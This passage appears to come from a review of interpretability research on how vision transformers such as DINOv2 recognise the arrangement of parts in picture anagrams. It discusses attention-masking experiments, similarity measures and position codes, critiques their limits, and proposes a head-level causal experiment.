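Transformers allow a more direct test, because patches can exchange information only through attention and a researcher can block chosen links. Doshi and colleagues did this in DINOv2-B/14, which had recognised 44 of the anagram pairs. The network cuts a picture into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. The researchers restricted one block at a time (an attention step and the ordinary units that follow it), so that each patch could take information either only from patches within a set distance or only from patches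 beyond it. They set the distance at one or two steps, counted up, down, left or right. The extra list that collects information for the final answer could still draw on every patch.

| What each patch could use | Patches available, limit of 1 | Patches available, limit of 2 | Effect on anagram recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only near patches | 5 of 256 | 13 of 256 | Large loss in middle blocks, less in early and late ones |
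| Only far patches | 251 of 256 | 243 of 256 | Little or none |

(The counts are for patches away from the picture's edge.)

The extra list followed the same pattern. Its contents differed substantially from those in the intact network when only near patches were available in a middle block, but hardly changed when only far patches were available. Doshi and colleagues repeated the test on the supervised ViT-B/16, which had recognised only 17 pairs, and found that it depended less on long-range attention.

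The masks are the strongest evidence so far on how a network recognises arrangement, because the pictures stayed the same and only the links changed. Blocking the links between patches did substantial harm, even though the extra list still received information from every patch. This counts against the simpler explanation that each patch supplies evidence such as "ear at the top left" and the extra list adds it all up, since the mask should then have done little harm. The mask did much less damage in early and late blocks, so it did not simply break the network.

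However, "long-range" covers quite short distances here. With a limit of two steps, the near region is 70 pixels (five patches) across at its widest, and a puzzle piece is 64 pixels wide. The experiment therefore shows that information has to travel further than about one piece, but that could be just to the next piece rather than from one end of the animal to the other. Masks with limits of four, six and eight steps would help to show how far it has to travel.

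The two masks also remove very different numbers of links. With a limit of two steps, the near-only mask removes 243 of a patch's 256 links and the far-only mask removes 13, so some of the difference in damage could come from the number of links lost. A fairer comparison would leave each patch with 13 links in both conditions, to near patches in one and to randomly chosen far patches in the other. Doshi and colleagues also go too far when they call interactions beyond two patches sufficient, because the far-only mask left nearly all the links in place and the other blocks could still use short-range attention.

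The comparison with ViT-B/16 involves only two networks, which also differ in their training. ViT-B/16's score also could not have fallen as far, because it had only 17 pairs to lose, compared with 44 for DINOv2, although the contents of its extra list could have changed just as much as DINOv2's.

### From shared pieces to shared animals

Masking attention works only in networks that have attention. To compare all kinds of network, Doshi and colleagues measured how similar a network's activity was for two pictures. They used 60 pairs of each of three types:

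- the same pieces forming different animals, such as a wolf and an elephant
- different pieces forming different animals
- different pieces forming the same animal, such as two wolves

If S is the average similarity for a type of pair, then

piece influence = S(same pieces, different animals) − S(different pieces, different animals)

category influence = S(same animal) − S(different animals)

EVA-CLIP G/14, a transformer trained on captioned pictures, did well on the anagrams. In its early layers, pictures made of the same pieces had the most similar representations. Just past the middle of the network, the representations of pictures of the same animal began to grow more similar. In the final layers, sharing all 16 pieces had no effect on similarity. In ResNet-50, shared pieces remained the main influence on similarity through to the last layer.

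Across the networks, the anagram score correlated with category influence at the last layer (0.80) and with piece influence (−0.70). Unlike the masking results, these correlations are not causal evidence, because measuring similarity changes nothing inside a network. The networks also differ in design, training data and objective, any of which could affect both the score and the similarities.

The last-layer correlations are also close to what one would expect from the score, because a network that correctly labels both pictures in a pair has to represent them differently just before its output. The change at mid-depth in EVA-CLIP is more informative, since the definition of the score doesn't determine where it should happen. It is also at roughly the same depth as the blocks where masking did the most damage in DINOv2, though that is a different network.

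### Keeping content and position apart

Long-range attention can bring a distant ear and paw together, but the network also has to know which was above the other. We can see how attention might use position by treating each patch's list of numbers as a content part c plus a position part p. An attention head compares patches i and j through a table of learned weights, M, and the comparison splits into four terms:

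(cᵢ + pᵢ)M(cⱼ + pⱼ) = cᵢMcⱼ + cᵢMpⱼ + pᵢMcⱼ + pᵢMpⱼ

The first term could link two patches of fur wherever they are. The last could link each patch to the one three places below it, whatever the patches contain. The middle terms combine content and position, and could link a patch that contains an eye to a certain region of the picture.

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses a more careful decomposition to measure these interactions in trained networks. It finds that attention heads specialise in content-content, content-position or position-position interactions. In supervised transformers, the two-dimensional layout of the position codes collapses to nearly one dimension by the middle of the network. This would make rows and columns hard to tell apart in their middle layers, the same depth at which DINOv2 does its long-range processing.

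*When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that in networks with high anagram scores, deeper layers preserve the layout of positions while each patch's content picks up information from distant patches. Removing that distant information in the middle blocks made the score collapse. Together, these findings suggest that one head could retrieve information about whatever lies below a patch, and the ordinary units after it could test whether the result fits, for example a leg below a body. But nobody has yet shown that particular heads and units in DINOv2 do this.

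Researchers have come closer to identifying individual attention heads for simpler kinds of grouping. *I Walk the Line* (2026) looked for heads that link a patch on an object's outline to the neighbouring patches that continue the same curve. Most of these heads were in the first four layers, and largely the same ones stood out for drawn blobs, curves and ImageNet pictures. When the researchers switched them off, probes became worse at telling which patches belonged to the same object, and accuracy fell more for intact objects than for scrambled ones. This explains how a transformer can follow a contour from one patch to the next. But the researchers measured the effect by probe accuracy, so it remains open whether the network needs these heads to name the object.

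*Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) measured what each head contributes when a network can complete a figure with either a convex or a concave outline. Each head adds a list of numbers to the network's running total. Multiplying that list by the codes for the two completions shows which one the head pushes the network towards, and how strongly. Early heads barely pushed towards either. Later heads pushed strongly in both directions, and their combined effect was usually towards the convex completion. A similar measurement for "wolf" and "elephant" would be a good way to choose heads for closer study.

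### Where whole objects are

Models that answer questions about pictures also have to keep track of position, if only to avoid attributing one object's colour to another. Assouel and colleagues made a model report the wrong object's colour by swapping position codes, and they also used the codes to repair errors.

With nine objects in a grid, the model described the missing one correctly 99% of the time when the objects were distinctive, but 89% when they shared colours and shapes. The position codes were weaker in the second case. Replacing the activity in layer 18 with its average for the same target position in scenes of distinctive objects raised accuracy from 89% to 94%. With 16 objects, the same replacement raised accuracy from 59% to 70%, compared with 79% for distinctive objects. Weak position codes therefore seem to cause about half of the drop in accuracy.

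*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) studies Molmo, a model trained to count objects by writing the coordinates of each in turn. As Molmo wrote each pair of coordinates, attention in layer 19 centred on the matching object. When the researchers replaced the attention for one object with the attention for a later one, the model continued from the later object and skipped those in between. They traced this effect to a small set of heads in layer 19.

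Both studies concern the positions of separate objects, and a model could handle those well without registering how the parts of any one object are arranged. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found signs that the two abilities are separate. They shuffled all of a picture's patches after the image encoder had finished and before passing them to LLaVA's language model. The smaller LLaVA's score for locating objects fell from 35.3% to 1.9%, but its score for naming them rose slightly, from 58.1% to 62.4%. The language model evidently doesn't need the layout of the patches to name an object, so if the arrangement of parts matters for naming, the image encoder must already have used it.

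### An experiment on a single spatial relation

The masking results narrow the search to the middle blocks and to links longer than about one puzzle piece. They do not identify a head that registers, for instance, that the ears are above the legs. The anagrams would suit an experiment that could, because both pictures in a pair contain the same pieces. If one shrank each piece from 64 to 56 pixels before assembling the pictures, it would cover exactly 4 × 4 of DINOv2's patches, and every patch in the wolf would have an identical twin in the elephant. The experiment could then go like this:

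1. Choose pairs in which the network recognises both animals.
2. Run the wolf picture, but give one head in a middle block the link strengths that the same patches had in the elephant picture. Repeat this for every head, and for groups of heads in case several do the same job. The heads that move the answer from "wolf" towards "elephant" are the candidates.
3. State the relation that a candidate registers, such as "ear piece above leg piece". Move the two pieces together to another part of the picture, which should leave the link between them strong, and then exchange them, which should weaken it.
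4. Back in the original wolf picture, exchange only the position codes that this head uses for the two pieces, and predict from the stated relation how the scores for the two animals should change. As controls, make the same exchange in other heads, and for pairs of pieces that this head is not supposed to compare.
5. Replace the head with a handwritten rule for the relation, and test the network on new anagrams.

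If the exchange in step 4 shifts the answer towards "elephant" as predicted, and the handwritten rule preserves recognition in step 5, researchers will have found a head's causal role in recognising an arrangement. If the network becomes less certain, or starts to answer "frog", they will know only that the head affects the network's output.
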